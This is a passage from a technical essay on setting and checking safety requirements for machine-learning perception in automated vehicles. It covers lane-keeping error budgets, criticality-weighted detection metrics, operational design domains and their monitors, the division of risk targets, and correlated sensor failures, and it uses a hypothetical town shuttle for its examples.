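Contracts also suit some tasks better than others. Researchers have applied them to lane keeping, formation flight and automatic landing (the subject of *Refining Perception Contracts*, 2023). In these tasks, a few distances and angles describe most of what the controller needs. A street with 20 pedestrians, some of them behind parked vans, is much harder to describe this way.

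### From spare lane width to position error

Lane keeping shows how a bound on perception error can begin with a tape measure. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, consider a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.7 metres wide, on a US highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). When the car is in the middle, the space on each side is

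(3.7 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.95 metres.

If the perception system places the car half a metre too far left, the controller will steer it half a metre too far right. An error of 0.95 metres would therefore take the car to the edge of its lane even with perfect steering. The permitted error has to be smaller:

permitted position error = 0.95 − allowance for everything else.

Shahbeigi and colleagues set the limit at 0.66 metres. This leaves 0.29 of the 0.95 metres for everything else, which could include imprecise steering and a safety margin. They defer the full derivation to a later paper, so readers can check the 0.95 figure but not the 0.66.

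The limit then leads to requirements for the network. In the table, recall is the share of real lane markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area |
| Perception system | No position error above 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row; no extrapolation from old lane markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
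| Network | Accuracy of at least 88.9%, recall above 91%, precision above 99.5%, and a mean squared position error below "0.66 m" |

The upper two levels also carry failure probabilities, whose division among components is a separate problem.

Because Shahbeigi and colleagues publish the chain, outsiders can look for weaknesses in it, such as the time limit. The paper's figures imply 100 images a second, so 143 images last 1.43 seconds. The requirement does not limit the size of an error that ends sooner, but a car that accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for 1.43 seconds moves about a metre, which is enough to leave the lane.

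The position requirement for the network has a problem with units. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the limit the requirement is meant to enforce. The accuracy requirement is also looser than the analysis behind it, which models errors that persist from image to image and gives a maximum error rate of 2.7%. The final requirement allows 11.1%, on the grounds that other parts of the system and validation results compensate.

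Engineers could correct all of this, but an accuracy score alone would have given them no reason to look. They would also have to recheck the chain whenever they retrain the network. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an interview study, identifies incomplete links between safety claims and models' changing behaviour as a problem in industry.

### Counting the errors that matter

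Even a well-derived limit on accuracy can count a harmless miss the same as a fatal one. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) points out that a detector that finds two of four vehicles has a recall of 0.5 whichever two it misses. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaching a junction fails to detect another car coming from the left, which leads to a collision. Over 28 images, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's own safety score, which accounts for the shrinking distance, falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

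One remedy is to weight each object by the danger it presents. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines a safety-weighted recall, in essence

weighted recall = (total criticality of detected objects) / (total criticality of all objects).

Suppose the shuttle's camera shows one woman in its braking path, with a criticality of 1, and nine people far down the pavement, with a criticality of 0.05 each. Their total criticality is 1.45.

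| The detector misses | Ordinary recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| One person on the pavement | 90% | 97% |
| The woman in the braking path | 90% | 31% |

The weights in this example are arbitrary, so a manufacturer could choose ones that make its detector look good. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces this problem by using physical quantities. It scores a missed object by the peak braking the miss would require, and a ghost object by the speed the vehicle would lose. For the shuttle, a one-second miss that begins when a pedestrian is 30 metres away requires braking at about 2 m/s². The same miss at 18 metres requires 6.3 m/s², but the shuttle brakes at only 4 m/s².

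Developers can also use such weights in training. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) does this, and treats pedestrians as critical if they are within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision. Only 159 pedestrians, about 2.1% of those in its validation data, met this definition, so a detector could miss all of them and lose only 2.1 percentage points of overall recall. The cut-off has to suit the vehicle, though. The shuttle travels 14 metres in 1.7 seconds and needs 12.9 metres to stop, so by the time a pedestrian counts as critical, it could have only about a tenth of a second to spare.

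Weighting detections by immediate danger can also undervalue early ones. A child on the pavement is in no danger until she runs into the road, but a shuttle that has tracked her for three seconds can better predict that she will run than one that has just detected her. In Tempe, Uber's software lost track of the woman's movement while the car could still have stopped, so a metric that counted only the last 20 metres would have missed most of that failure.

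It is also uncertain how well any of these scores predicts real crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against collision rates in a simulation where the detector's errors affect how the car drives. This is better evidence than an argument that the weights look sensible, but its value depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) acknowledges that its score evaluates only perception, so it cannot guarantee the safety of a whole vehicle.

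Concentrating on dangerous cases also leaves testers with far fewer examples. Even if a detector found all 159 pedestrians in the critical zone, its true miss rate for people there could still be as high as 1.9%, at 95% confidence. To collect 3,000 such encounters, the number of approaches in the shuttle's safety case, a town would have to label more than 140,000 people.

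## The case for restricting and monitoring the operating environment

The shuttle's makers can't measure the detector's errors in every condition, but they can list the conditions in which they have tested the detector, let the shuttle drive only in those, and equip the shuttle to detect when it has left them. For example, a detector that fails in snow does no harm if the shuttle stays in the depot when it snows.

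This demands much less evidence than a target that has to hold everywhere. The makers needn't understand why low sun defeats the detector in order to keep shuttles off an eastbound street at dawn. They can also restrict the speed instead of the place. At 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) the shuttle stops in

5.56 × 0.5 + 5.56² / (2 × 4) ≈ 6.6 metres,

about half of what it needs at 30 km/h. If rain shortens the range at which the detector reliably finds people to 8 metres, a shuttle at 20 km/h can still stop in time with the same network.

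### Writing the ODD down

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the conditions of an ODD into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions (weather, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). An earlier British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), set out the same three groups. BSI withdrew that specification in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503.

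Khastgir includes a real example, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its operational design domain (ODD) permits space shared with pedestrians, rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s, and it excludes ice, potholes and ruts. The ODD is given both as a checklist and in sentences, but the checklist permits only shallow snow and standing water on the ground, while the sentences permit both with no depth limit.

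Software can help prevent such mismatches. In April 2025, ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development tools, released the first version of its OpenODD format (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can use it to write an ODD as rules that include or exclude conditions, and to translate the rules between formats such as spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text data format. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM listed further uses, such as checking whether a test scenario or recorded drive lies inside the ODD.

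An ODD for the shuttle might look like this:

| Condition | The shuttle may drive | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Route | On mapped streets in the town | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h, or 20 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm/h | Wheel sensors and a rain gauge |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over a minute | Rain gauge |
| Snow and ice | Not at all | Forecast and thermometer |
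| Sun | Not towards a clear sun less than 10° above the horizon | Clock, map and a light sensor |
| Road users | Among pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists and animals | The detector itself |

The operator can choose the vehicle's route, speed and hours, but not who steps into the road. ISO therefore distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in which the vehicle will have to work. It expects that in practice no ODD will cover all of that domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves the ODD. According to ASAM's concept paper, the list of conditions that defines an ODD can never be complete, although each condition on it needs a sharp boundary.

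### Human categories and the network's own

Even a precise boundary can be hard to apply. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h and heavy above 7.6 mm/h, but warns that rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres. If rain falls at 0.5 mm/h for 50 seconds and at 9.5 mm/h for ten, the average over the minute is 2 mm/h, which counts as light. A shuttle at 30 km/h travels 83 metres during those ten seconds of heavy rain.

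A limit on weather conditions may also be set on the wrong quantity. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) compares describing weather by physical properties, such as droplet size, with describing it by visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to the effect on sensors, but visibility is easier for people to understand. Khastgir's classes of snowfall use visibility, although he notes that it applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light.

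Ryan and McDermid take this objection much further in their 2024 SAFECOMP position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* Engineers can design a physical component for a range of temperatures and fit a sensor to check that range. But a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the changes that cause it to make errors may not match conditions that people recognise, such as fog or rain. In their example, a network classified street art on a building as a bus. An ODD for that street could specify rain, light and lane width without mentioning street art. Engineers who relied on it to choose their tests would gain false confidence, and they argue that a more detailed ODD would at best "plug a few more holes".

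Their paper reports no experiment, but Shen and colleagues' comparison of image noise supports its argument, as does the behavior of SMIRK's safety cage, which rejected the road worker in clear daylight, well inside the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on automatic landing, also notes that the boundaries of a system's ODD don't always match those of the data that matter to its network.

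Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human ODD, training the network, and then examining it to find the conditions in which it works. Engineers would translate any gaps between the two into terms usable in a safety analysis and look for a remedy elsewhere in the vehicle. They would retrain the network only if a gap was severe and had no better remedy. The vehicle would then monitor the network's actual domain. For the shuttle, the examination might show that the detector works in rain but fails when wet tarmac reflects shop lights, so the monitor should detect such reflections.

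It is unclear how feasible this is, because someone has to translate the network's internal representation into descriptions of streets, and each retraining may move the boundaries. But developers can take a smaller step without solving either problem, by testing whether a result from one human-defined category carries over to the next.

### Carrying a target into new conditions

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, carried out such a test on a lidar car detector made up of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The detector reports a car only if at least three of the networks find it. It then calculates each detection's uncertainty, either from how much the networks' boxes disagree (the spatial measure) or from how low their average confidence is (the existence measure).

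The software rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner. The performance target is

average over frames of (wrong accepted detections / all accepted detections) ≤ α,

where a frame is one lidar scan and α is the limit. A stricter threshold removes more ghost cars, but also more real ones.

Patel and Jung choose the threshold with a statistical method called Learn then Test:

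1. They fix the limit and an error probability, here 5%, and list the candidate thresholds.
2. They begin with the strictest candidate and test the hypothesis that its true share of wrong detections is above the limit. The candidate passes if the recordings reject this hypothesis at the 5% level.
3. They move to looser candidates until one fails, and keep the last one that passed.

If the recordings are independent samples of one condition, the chosen threshold meets the limit in that condition with at least 95% probability. This guarantee doesn't extend to other conditions, so Patel and Jung apply the same threshold to recordings from a new condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target holds if the whole interval is at or below the limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

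They compared near with far cars, clear weather with rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own separately trained detector. Before seeing any results they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They divided the recordings at random in five different ways. If every frame counts as an independent sample, the main results are as follows, where "failed" means for at least one of the two uncertainty measures:

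| Threshold carried | At the 1% limit | At the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| From near to far | Failed in one of five divisions (KITTI) | Failed in at least four of five |
| From far to near | Failed in three of five (nuScenes) | Held in all five |
| From clear weather to rain | No failure shown | Failed in at least four of five |
| From rain to clear weather | No failure shown | Held in all five |
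| From nuScenes to KITTI | Failed in all five | Failed in all five |

There were too few frames to select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%. The five divisions also reuse the same recordings, so the five failures are not independent evidence.

Where the target did hold at 1%, the threshold rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that reports nothing has no false detections, so if the only limit is on false detections, a detector can meet it by reporting very little. A shuttle could meet that limit while missing most of the people in front of it. Patel and Jung call for a second target, for missed objects.

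The rain results also show that a common test score, AUROC, can mislead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. For the existence measure, it improved slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, even though the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% with the threshold chosen at the 10% limit. Rain increased the number of wrong detections and changed how they were spread over the frames, and AUROC doesn't reflect either change.

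However, frames in nuScenes are not independent, because consecutive frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same place. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with each continuous recording as one sample. A 1% limit then requires at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, even if none contains an accepted wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings. In the repeated analysis, only five of 240 results were decided, all in the detector's favour at the 10% limit. No question about transfer was decided at the three target limits.

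The shuttle's makers should treat an undecided condition as unverified. If the detector has met its target only in dry weather, they should keep rain outside the operational design domain (ODD) until they have recorded enough separate rainy drives to test it in rain. If the detector then misses its target, they can either choose a new threshold for rain, which requires the vehicle to detect rain reliably, or keep rain outside the ODD.

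The study's rain category is crude. It includes every daytime scene whose text description contains the word "rain", whether rain was falling or the road was only wet. These scenes also differ from the clear ones in place and traffic. The results therefore don't show that rain caused the extra errors. They also come from one type of detector, which found fewer than half of the labelled cars on nuScenes.

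### Noticing the exit

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safe handling of an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) into three claims: the vehicle classifies each condition correctly, recognises when the combination lies outside the ODD, and then carries out a safe manoeuvre. If the vehicle often fails to recognise heavy snow, for example, the residual risk rises, and its makers may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

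Checking operating conditions against the operational design domain (ODD) works for conditions the ODD lists. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes a gap between the ODD and what the network has learned of it. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, but poor training data can also leave a network unprepared for something inside its ODD. A monitor has to watch the network or its input to detect such cases.

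*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two such monitors. The Function Monitor compares the object lists from two networks, one for the camera and one for lidar. It compares only objects inside a zone around the car, because disagreements about distant objects would cause constant alarms. The zone grows with speed and braking distance. The Anomaly Monitor checks for camera input unlike the training data. It can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

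The researchers tested each monitor in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. For the Function Monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. For the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After they retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded.

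The demonstrations show that the monitors can work, but not how often they do. Aslam and colleagues report no rates of missed or false alarms, and their second test repeated the scene they had used for retraining. With only two networks, a disagreement also doesn't show which one is right, and no alarm sounds if both miss the same pedestrian.

The design includes a simpler fallback for when the Anomaly Monitor raises an alarm. It groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape, treating cylinders as pedestrians and rectangles as vehicles. This would let a car continue slowly instead of stopping, but the researchers have not yet tested switching to the fallback.

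### What missed and false alarms cost

Suppose that the shuttles spend 1% of their 438,000 hours a year in conditions that defeat the detector, and that they seriously injure people there at a rate of 100 per million hours. Those 4,380 hours cause 0.44 injuries a year. A monitor that catches 90% of them, and stops the shuttle safely each time, prevents

4,380 × 0.0001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.39 injuries a year.

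This assumes that the hours the monitor misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. If the missed tenth accounts for half of the risk, because the strangest situations cause both the detector and the monitor to fail, the monitor prevents only 0.22.

False alarms work against this benefit. Suppose that one unnecessary stop in a million seriously injures someone, such as a passenger who falls or a cyclist riding close behind. Over the remaining 434,000 hours, the result depends almost entirely on how often the monitor is wrong:

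| False stops per shuttle | Stops a year | Injuries they cause | Net effect at 0.39 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 hours | 4,340 | 0.004 | 0.39 fewer injuries |
| One an hour | 434,000 | 0.43 | 0.04 more |
| One in 100 seconds | 15.6 million | 15.6 | 15 more |

The bottom row corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image, at ten images a second. To reach the top row, the monitor could raise only one false alarm per 3.6 million images. The injury rates are invented, and a town would need to measure the risk of a stop before relying on this balance.

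To reduce false alarms, makers can require several suspicious images in a row before the shuttle reacts. Waiting for five images takes half a second, in which the shuttle travels another 4 metres. Uber made a similar trade-off with its one-second braking delay. A gentler response, such as slowing to 20 km/h, makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the monitor can be more sensitive.

### Where restriction runs out

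Some boundaries are hard to sense. A shuttle may not detect ice until it slides, and no instrument measures whether a passer-by's coat is unusual. An operator can use temperature as a proxy for ice and suspend the service whenever it falls below 3 °C. Combining several imperfect signals can also work better than relying on one. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, uses a network of conditional probabilities to combine lane markings, landmarks and a map into an estimate of whether a vehicle has left its ODD. Neither approach helps with a condition that nobody has thought of, so there the shuttle depends on its detector of unfamiliar input. How much remains unseen inside the ODD is a separate statistical question.

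Conditions can also change after the shuttle has set out. Khastgir's specification allows a vehicle to respond to an imminent change by stopping or switching to a restricted mode. The makers can also leave a margin, for example by ending the service at 5 mm/h of rain if they have verified the detector up to 10 mm/h. A margin protects against gradual changes but not sudden ones, such as when the shuttle turns a corner into low sun.

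Stopping is a poor response if the shuttle is on a crossing or in front of an ambulance. The usual proposal is for it to slow down and continue to a safe place, with help from a remote operator if necessary. Aslam and colleagues include a control centre from which people can change a vehicle's settings or drive it remotely. Remote help works well for a single shuttle with a dirty lens, but in a cloudburst all 100 shuttles may need it at once. If each takes five minutes and the town employs five operators, the last passengers wait 100 minutes. The town would need a fallback that works without operators, or enough warning to clear the streets before the rain arrives.

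A narrow ODD can also make the service useless. If rain falls in 8% of operating hours, a fleet that avoids it loses about 35,000 hours a year, and these are the hours when people least want to walk. Some would drive instead, and the shuttles' record would not include their risk. Khastgir expects makers to start with a narrow ODD and widen it as they gather evidence. This is sensible but slow, because at Patel and Jung's 1% limit, adding rain would require at least 667 separate recordings, and several drives through the same storm would not count as fully independent.

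A town can guard against a uselessly narrow operational design domain (ODD) by writing down the conditions it needs before it chooses a manufacturer. Both Khastgir and ISO mention city councils that use an ODD this way when buying a service. If the council's list includes rain and wheelchair users, it can reject a shuttle whose safety evidence covers only people on foot in dry weather.

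## Can a vehicle-level target be divided down to the perception system?

A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour applies to the whole shuttle, but the developers of its pedestrian detector need to know how many pedestrians it may miss. Supporters of numerical limits assume that engineers can calculate this by giving each component a share of the permitted risk, as aircraft makers do. Critics reply that a detector's errors depend on the street, the light and the people in view, and that many of these errors have a common cause. Multiplying separately measured failure rates can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

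### The harm-rate formula

Annex C of ISO 21448 contains an example of such a calculation:

acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(not avoided) × P(severe harm)

- The **rate of hazardous behaviour** is how often per hour the vehicle does something dangerous, such as driving on towards a person.
- **P(exposure)** is the probability that this happens where it can hurt someone.
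- **P(not avoided)** is the probability that nobody then prevents the accident, for example by jumping clear.
- **P(severe harm)** is the probability that the accident causes harm of the severity that the limit covers.

Developers take the acceptable rate from the acceptance criterion and the three probabilities from field data, then solve for the rate of hazardous behaviour.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues correct this formula in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* by making each probability conditional on everything earlier in the chain. For example, the formula needs how often pedestrians jump clear when the detector has failed, rather than how often they do in general, because the detector may fail mainly in conditions where they can't.

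The formula also has only one path to each harm, but real harms have several. In the paper's example, a sheet of ice from a lorry's roof can hit an automated car because the car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. Finally, the three probabilities depend on the vehicle under test. A car that drives more on motorways meets more lorries, so its makers can't simply copy the exposure figure from other traffic.

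Their corrected version is a sum over all known combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(condition) × P(behaviour, given the condition) × P(event, given both) × P(harm, given all three)

This supports the case for dividing a target. The inequality holds even if the combinations overlap, because adding overlapping probabilities can only overstate the total. But it assumes that all harm comes from combinations the makers have identified, so they need to reserve part of the limit for those they haven't.

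Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, divided risk by visibility in a similar way. They shortened the range of a vehicle's lidar in steps, in a test scenario at up to 80 km/h. The vehicle never hit the obstacle when the lidar range was 45 metres or more, but hit it in 66% of tests at 30 metres and in every test at 20 and 15 metres. After weighting by frequency and severity, they found 2.7 times as much risk at 20 metres as at 15, because they assumed visibility falls to 20 metres more often. The assumed frequencies follow a simple exponential curve, so real weather records could change the ranking.

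### One missed pedestrian in a million

All the values in this example are invented. Suppose the town allots half of the 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour to perception. Each shuttle has two pedestrian conflicts an hour, meaning encounters in which it will hit someone unless one of them reacts. If the detector misses the person, or reports them too late, the shuttle doesn't brake. Half of these pedestrians fail to save themselves, and 5% of those hit die. A conflict already includes a person in the shuttle's path, so P(exposure) is 1. If m is the share of pedestrians that the detector misses,

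5 × 10⁻⁸ = (2 × m) × 1 × 0.5 × 0.05, so m = 10⁻⁶.

The detector may therefore miss at most one pedestrian per million conflicts. The fleet has 876,000 conflicts a year, so at this limit it would miss just under one pedestrian a year, hit one about every two years and kill one about every 46 years.

Allotting half of the acceptable risk to perception is a policy choice. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, suggest a share between a tenth and a half, and call for more research on the figure. If perception were allotted a tenth, the detector could miss only one pedestrian in five million. The example also assigns perception's whole share to missed pedestrians, leaving none for missed cyclists or for ghost objects that make the shuttle brake.

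The other values can change once the shuttles are in service. If people learn that shuttles always stop, they may step out more often and watch less carefully. If there were four conflicts an hour and 80% of missed pedestrians failed to save themselves, the limit would tighten to one in 3.2 million. The same detector, unchanged, could then be too dangerous even though it met the original requirement.

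An average miss rate can also satisfy the requirement while the shuttle exceeds its limit on deaths. Suppose that 10% of conflicts happen in rain after dark, and that the detector misses one person in 100,000 then and nobody at other times. Its average is exactly one in a million. But if 90% of pedestrians fail to save themselves in the dark and wet, the shuttle causes

2 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 × 0.05 = 9 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour,

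which is 80% more than perception's share. This is the error that Putze and colleagues' first correction prevents. The makers can fix it by setting a separate miss rate for rain after dark, provided that they know the detector has trouble there.

### Working back from a crash

In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive requirements for motorway driving. They start with a limit on crash severity and calculate the largest perception error that keeps a crash within it, much as a perception contract starts from what the controller can tolerate.

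In Yu and colleagues' most demanding case, a car at 130 km/h follows one at 80 km/h, and the car in front brakes hard. The following car needs a gap of 109.4 metres. If its perception system overestimates the gap, the car brakes too late and hits the one in front. Yu and colleagues accept a difference in speed of up to 50 km/h at impact, which gives a maximum position error of 17 metres. This is close to the 16 metres that a car braking at 6 m/s² would still need to stop from 50 km/h. They also limit the speed error to about 10 km/h, because a larger one would have the same effect as a position error above 17 metres.

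These figures don't apply to the shuttle. It never exceeds 30 km/h, so a limit of 50 km/h at impact would permit any error, and a pedestrian has no crumple zone. If the makers limited the impact speed to 10 km/h, the largest permissible error would be about one metre.

For missed vehicles, Yu and colleagues used recorded motorway traffic. They simulated a following car that failed to detect the vehicle in front for a set time, and counted how often this led to a collision at each distance. They then divided a limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, taken from US accident rates, among the distance bands. For misses lasting one second, the results include:

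| Distance to the vehicle in front | Permitted misses per hour | Roughly one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

The permitted miss rate is about 300 times higher in the farthest distance band than in the nearest. A single miss rate for all distances would be too strict at long range or too lenient at short range, so dividing the target gives developers useful guidance in this case.

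The next step, dividing the perception system's target among its sensors, is much less convincing. Yu and colleagues used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They varied the errors of a camera detector and a lidar detector and fitted a linear model of how these errors affect the object-tracking software. They concluded that the camera detector could be allowed to miss up to 9.67% of objects and the lidar detector up to 3.49%. But the tracking software originally missed 4.8%, and the target was 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, about 8,000 times lower, so a linear model is a weak basis for extrapolating that far.

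Yu and colleagues' final check doesn't confirm the result either. They report that 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of images contained a miss and conclude that the system meets the target. That figure is 24 times the target, and it is a share of images, whereas the target is a rate per hour. At ten images a second, it means about five images with a miss every hour. They leave the joint failure of camera and lidar to future research, and the critics base their case mainly on this point.

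### Errors that last

A similar confusion of units arises if the shuttle's makers try to read the miss rate per encounter from the detector's accuracy per image. As the shuttle approaches a pedestrian, from 30 metres away down to the 13 metres it needs to stop, the camera takes about 20 images. Suppose that the detector misses her in 10% of images on average, and that the shuttle brakes if it finds her in any one of them. The chance of missing her throughout depends on how likely one miss is to follow another:

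| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing her in all 20 images |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 1.4% |

All four detectors have the same accuracy per image, but only two meet the requirement of one in a million.

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that successive images are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre, and only weakly correlated after ten metres. By this rule of thumb, the shuttle's 17-metre approach provides about two to 17 independent looks at the pedestrian. The chance of missing her in all of them is between one in 100 and one in 10¹⁷, which is far too wide a range for a requirement.

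The table also treats all pedestrians alike. If one person in 100,000 wears something that the detector never recognises, the detector misses ten people in a million even if it recognises everyone else. The makers therefore need to count missed encounters directly.

### Two channels with a common cause

Few developers would expect a single detector to miss only one pedestrian in a million, so the usual solution is redundancy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against combining camera, lidar and radar into one channel, because mud on the camera can then corrupt the combined output. It recommends separate subsystems that can each do the job alone.

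Suppose that the shuttle has a camera channel and a lidar channel, that each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the shuttle brakes if either finds someone. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person in

0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

of encounters, which is exactly the permitted rate. If they are correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation

P(both miss) ≈ c × p + p²,

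where p is each channel's miss rate and c is the correlation between the misses. For rare misses, c is roughly the share of one channel's misses that the other has in common with it, beyond those expected by chance.

| Correlation | Both channels miss | Compared with the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | equal |
| 1% | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times |
| 25% | 2.5 in 10,000 | 250 times |
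| 60% | 6 in 10,000 | 600 times |

Even a 1% common-cause share removes most of the benefit of the second channel. To meet the requirement with that share, each channel could miss only about one pedestrian in 10,000, a tenth of the earlier rate.

Two channels' misses can be correlated even if neither channel affects the other. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in wet dusk, where each channel misses 5% of people, and that each misses about 0.05% the rest of the time. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, and within each condition the misses are independent. But both miss the same person in about 25 encounters per million, nearly all of them in wet dusk. If the shuttles stay in the depot in wet dusk, the joint miss rate falls to 0.26 per million, well within the limit. Engineers can find this remedy by dividing the target by condition, but not from an overall correlation alone.

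Faults in shared equipment are harder to avoid. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently in some isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. The assumption is poor for software faults that delay or freeze data before the system combines them, and for calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor still appears healthy. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues conclude that anyone who simulates snow or fog in a test must apply it to all the sensors at once. A test that blinds the camera but leaves the lidar in clear air assumes that the two fail independently, when it should be checking whether they do.

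### How often networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between the errors of neural networks that classified small images. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on photographs of animals and vehicles. Using different network designs or starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, which is still far above the 1% that would be a problem for the shuttle.

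They also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. A strong penalty for shared errors brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

In the experiment closest to using different sensors, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.24. Each network was wrong about a quarter of the time, and all five were wrong in 3% of cases, compared with the about 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

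These correlations shouldn't be used in the shuttle calculation. The images were tiny, the networks were simple and wrong far more often than one time in 1,000, and different views of a digit are much more alike than a photograph and a radar echo. Real cameras, lidars and radars may well fail together less often. But the experiments show that developers can't assume two networks fail independently just because they were trained separately.

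Among the eighth of images on which a pair of networks was most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 or 1. Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers on mislabeled images. But if they are real errors, improving a detector until it makes only confident mistakes could leave it with the kind of mistake that a second network is least likely to catch.

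### BMW's framework

The most detailed attempt to divide a vehicle-level target down to the sensors comes from BMW and three partner organisations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its published numbers are only illustrative, so they provide little evidence of how safe the car is.

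In one example, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. The method cautiously estimates their miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car brakes if at least two of the three sensors find the pedestrian, so that a ghost object in a single channel can't make it brake. Assuming independence, the chance that at least two sensors miss her is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

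This figure happens to match the one for the shuttle's two channels with a 1% common cause, but there is no common cause here. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false braking but allows more misses. If the shuttle had three independent channels that each missed one in 1,000, and braked only when at least two agreed, it would have three joint misses per million. With two such channels, either of which could trigger the brakes, it would have one per million.

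Engineers using BMW's framework start by assuming independence and then look for reasons to reject it. For instance, radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two as independent understates the risk. For each hazardous scenario, engineers represent such links in a network of conditional probabilities and draw random encounters from it to estimate how often people would be injured.

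In one simulated scenario, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The first estimate was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The car's speed affected the risk most, so the engineers limited how much faster it may drive than traffic in the next lane. This reduced the risk without improving any sensor. Engineers given only a fixed miss rate for the detector would not have seen this option.

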